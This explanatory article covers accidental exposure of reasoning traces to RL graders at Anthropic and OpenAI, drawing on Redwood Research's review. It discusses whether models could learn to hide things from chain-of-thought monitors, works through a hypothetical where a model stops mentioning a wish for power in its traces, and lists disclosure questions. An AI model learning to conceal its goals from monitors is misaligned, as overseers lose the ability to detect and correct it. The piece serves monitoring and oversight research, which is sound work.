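If a developer fine-tunes a new model on text from an older one, the new model can acquire reasoning habits that come from the older model's training. Redwood Research writes that OpenAI sometimes uses supervised training on outputs from previous models, and worries that later models could inherit traces that are hard to monitor. It raises the same concern about Anthropic's "warm-start" data, the examples a model learns from before reinforcement learning begins.

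Suppose a faulty grader penalised one model for admitting to shortcuts, and the developer then used that model's traces as supervised training examples for the next one. The new model could learn from those examples not to admit to shortcuts either. If its own reinforcement learning never graded its traces, the developer could still accurately say so about that stage.

A commenter on Redwood Research's review suspects that supervised training on traces could be a problem even if they come from a well-behaved model, because it might teach the new model that its reasoning should look nice. The commenter is unsure how much this matters in practice, and guesses that it matters little if the supervised training comes before reinforcement learning.

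OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that model-generated data, like reinforcement learning, can increase a model's control over its trace, meaning its ability to follow instructions about how to write the trace. Researchers treat more control as a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it.

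In the earlier OpenAI study, by contrast, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math lost most of this ability during reinforcement learning. Whether the ability grows or shrinks evidently depends on the model and the training, but the traces changed in both cases. The ability can also remain very weak after extensive training. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, OpenAI reports that the model followed such instructions in only 0.3% of 10,000-character traces, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

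### Graders that received traces by mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI have found that some of their graders had access to traces. The table is based on Redwood Research's account of the Anthropic cases and its review of the OpenAI case.

| Model | Share of reinforcement learning affected | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not reported | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Below 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training | Technical error |
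| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes | A separate technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories | A grader with access to the trace |

An episode or trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool use. Opus 4.6 appears twice because two independent errors affected it. Anthropic had noticed the smaller error and described it in the model's system card, but the larger one went undetected for a long time.

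A comment on Redwood Research's post quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, according to which the larger error was limited to three kinds of task: using graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and technology problems. The 8% figure is then an average, and the share of exposed traces must have been higher for those three kinds of task and would have been close to zero for everything else. Any effect on the traces might be similarly uneven.

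Redwood Research argues that a simple audit would have found the larger error. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. At 1.5% the chance is 78%, and at 0.01% it is 1%. The auditor also has to know that exposure is a problem and look at the exact text the grader receives.

The post also suggests a test that a program could run at scale. It would take a finished attempt, change only the trace, and recompute the reward. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader isn't trace-blind. This tests the program as it actually runs, regardless of what its developers intended. Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch most of these errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, although it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic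 wild speculation.

In fairness to Anthropic, the post notes that the company did not rely much on being able to monitor traces when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting them was not a top priority. The post also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects graders with access to traces, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that several recent models had been affected. Knowledgeable outside observers had thus believed a claim about OpenAI's training that had exceptions, which OpenAI itself found only when it searched for them.

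### Did the exposure change GPT-5.4 Thinking?

OpenAI investigated the consequences and concluded they were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research, which received a draft in advance, mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The evidence comes from three kinds of test. OpenAI compared graders that received the trace with graders that didn't, and found no easily measured difference in their scores. It also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it deliberately trained on traces to see how much pressure it takes to change them. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than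 the accident had affected in any released model.

Redwood Research's main reservation is that these tests could miss a small effect that still matters. In the comparison of graders, adding the trace changed the scores about as little as slightly rewording the grader's instructions did. But Redwood points out that rewording alone might change 3% of the scores, so the test could easily miss a 1% change caused by the trace.

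The review illustrates the risk with a hypothetical case. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the reward in exactly those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning it while its traces stay the same in every other respect, so that the monitorability score doesn't change. The share of all trajectories involved would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives a figure ten times as large, which looks like a slip.)

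The formula for average credit gives an idea of how much training this would take. Suppose the remark appears in 0.1% of all attempts and has no effect on the task, which the model gets right 60% of the time. The faulty grader scores 1.5% of attempts and takes off a full point for the remark. The average push against the remark is

0.001 × 0.999 × 0.015 = 0.000015

The noise in a single attempt is about a thousand times as large as the push. If the remark stayed about as common, the accumulated push would match the typical accumulated noise after roughly 1.1 million attempts. That is far more than most academic experiments use, but it may not be much for a leading company. In a real model, the number would also depend on how many related remarks share the same parameters.

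Redwood Research considers the scale of training the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. OpenAI treats the amount of computing power it uses for reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Redwood's reviewer uses a hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of them and the trace changed 1% of its scores, 1.5 billion tokens would have been affected. The reviewer thinks it plausible that this is more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability.

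OpenAI's own experiments answer part of this objection because they directly compare numbers of affected samples. They measured properties such as how confident the trace sounds. The review finds the experiments compelling for those properties, but expects others, including how often a model mentions goals it shouldn't have, to change at different speeds. It suggests that OpenAI repeat the experiments to measure such mentions.

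The monitorability score also has weaknesses. It comes from a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, in which a monitor tries to infer from the trace whether the model did something of interest. The GPT-5.4 Thinking system card reports that the model scored somewhat lower overall than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking. Two groups of tests showed substantial declines. After reading the individual cases, OpenAI found that much of the decline might come from how the tests label answers. In one group, the model openly used a hint in its traces and the monitor flagged this, but the test counted the flag as an error because the hint had no visible effect on the final answer. The decline in the other group came entirely from one of its three tests, Anti-Scheming. OpenAI plans to leave out that test and the group with the hints until it has improved them. A steady score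 therefore makes a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, but it gives little information about rare remarks.

The reviewer tentatively estimates a chance of about 3% that the training taught the models to suppress remarks about power-seeking or similarly worrying matters. Even then, the traces would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But they would no longer provide earlier evidence that the models had such goals, and later models trained on their outputs might inherit the problem.

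How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research's review finds the company's account very reasonable if the missing details support it, but not convincing at all to someone who assumes that OpenAI chose what to report to persuade. Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on accidental exposure. Spillover from training on outputs and supervised training on older models' text could plausibly affect a model's traces more than a grader used in 1.5% of trajectories, and both would continue even if no grader could see the traces.

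### What a precise disclosure would answer

Outsiders can't check most of these matters from published documents, but some may soon get better access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. The team will have access to relevant training data and to records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives. It will assess, among other claims, whether training avoided giving models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

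A developer could replace "we never trained on the traces" with answers to the following questions.

- What did each part of the reward receive as input? This includes format checks, length penalties and penalties for drifting from a reference model, as well as graders that judge content.
- How did the developer check this? A decision made before training is weaker evidence than a test that changes the trace and recomputes the reward. If some graders failed the test, for which tasks, at what stage and in what share of attempts?
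- Did any supervised stage include reasoning traces? If so, who or what wrote them, and had a grader with access to traces helped to train the model they came from?
- Which tokens did the loss include in each stage?
- What qualities did the graders reward in the answer besides correctness, and had the people whose ratings trained those graders seen the traces?
- Did anyone repair tasks, remove data, stop a run or choose between versions of the model because of something they had read in a trace?
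- How did the traces change between the start and the end of training, and how rare a kind of remark could the measurements have detected?
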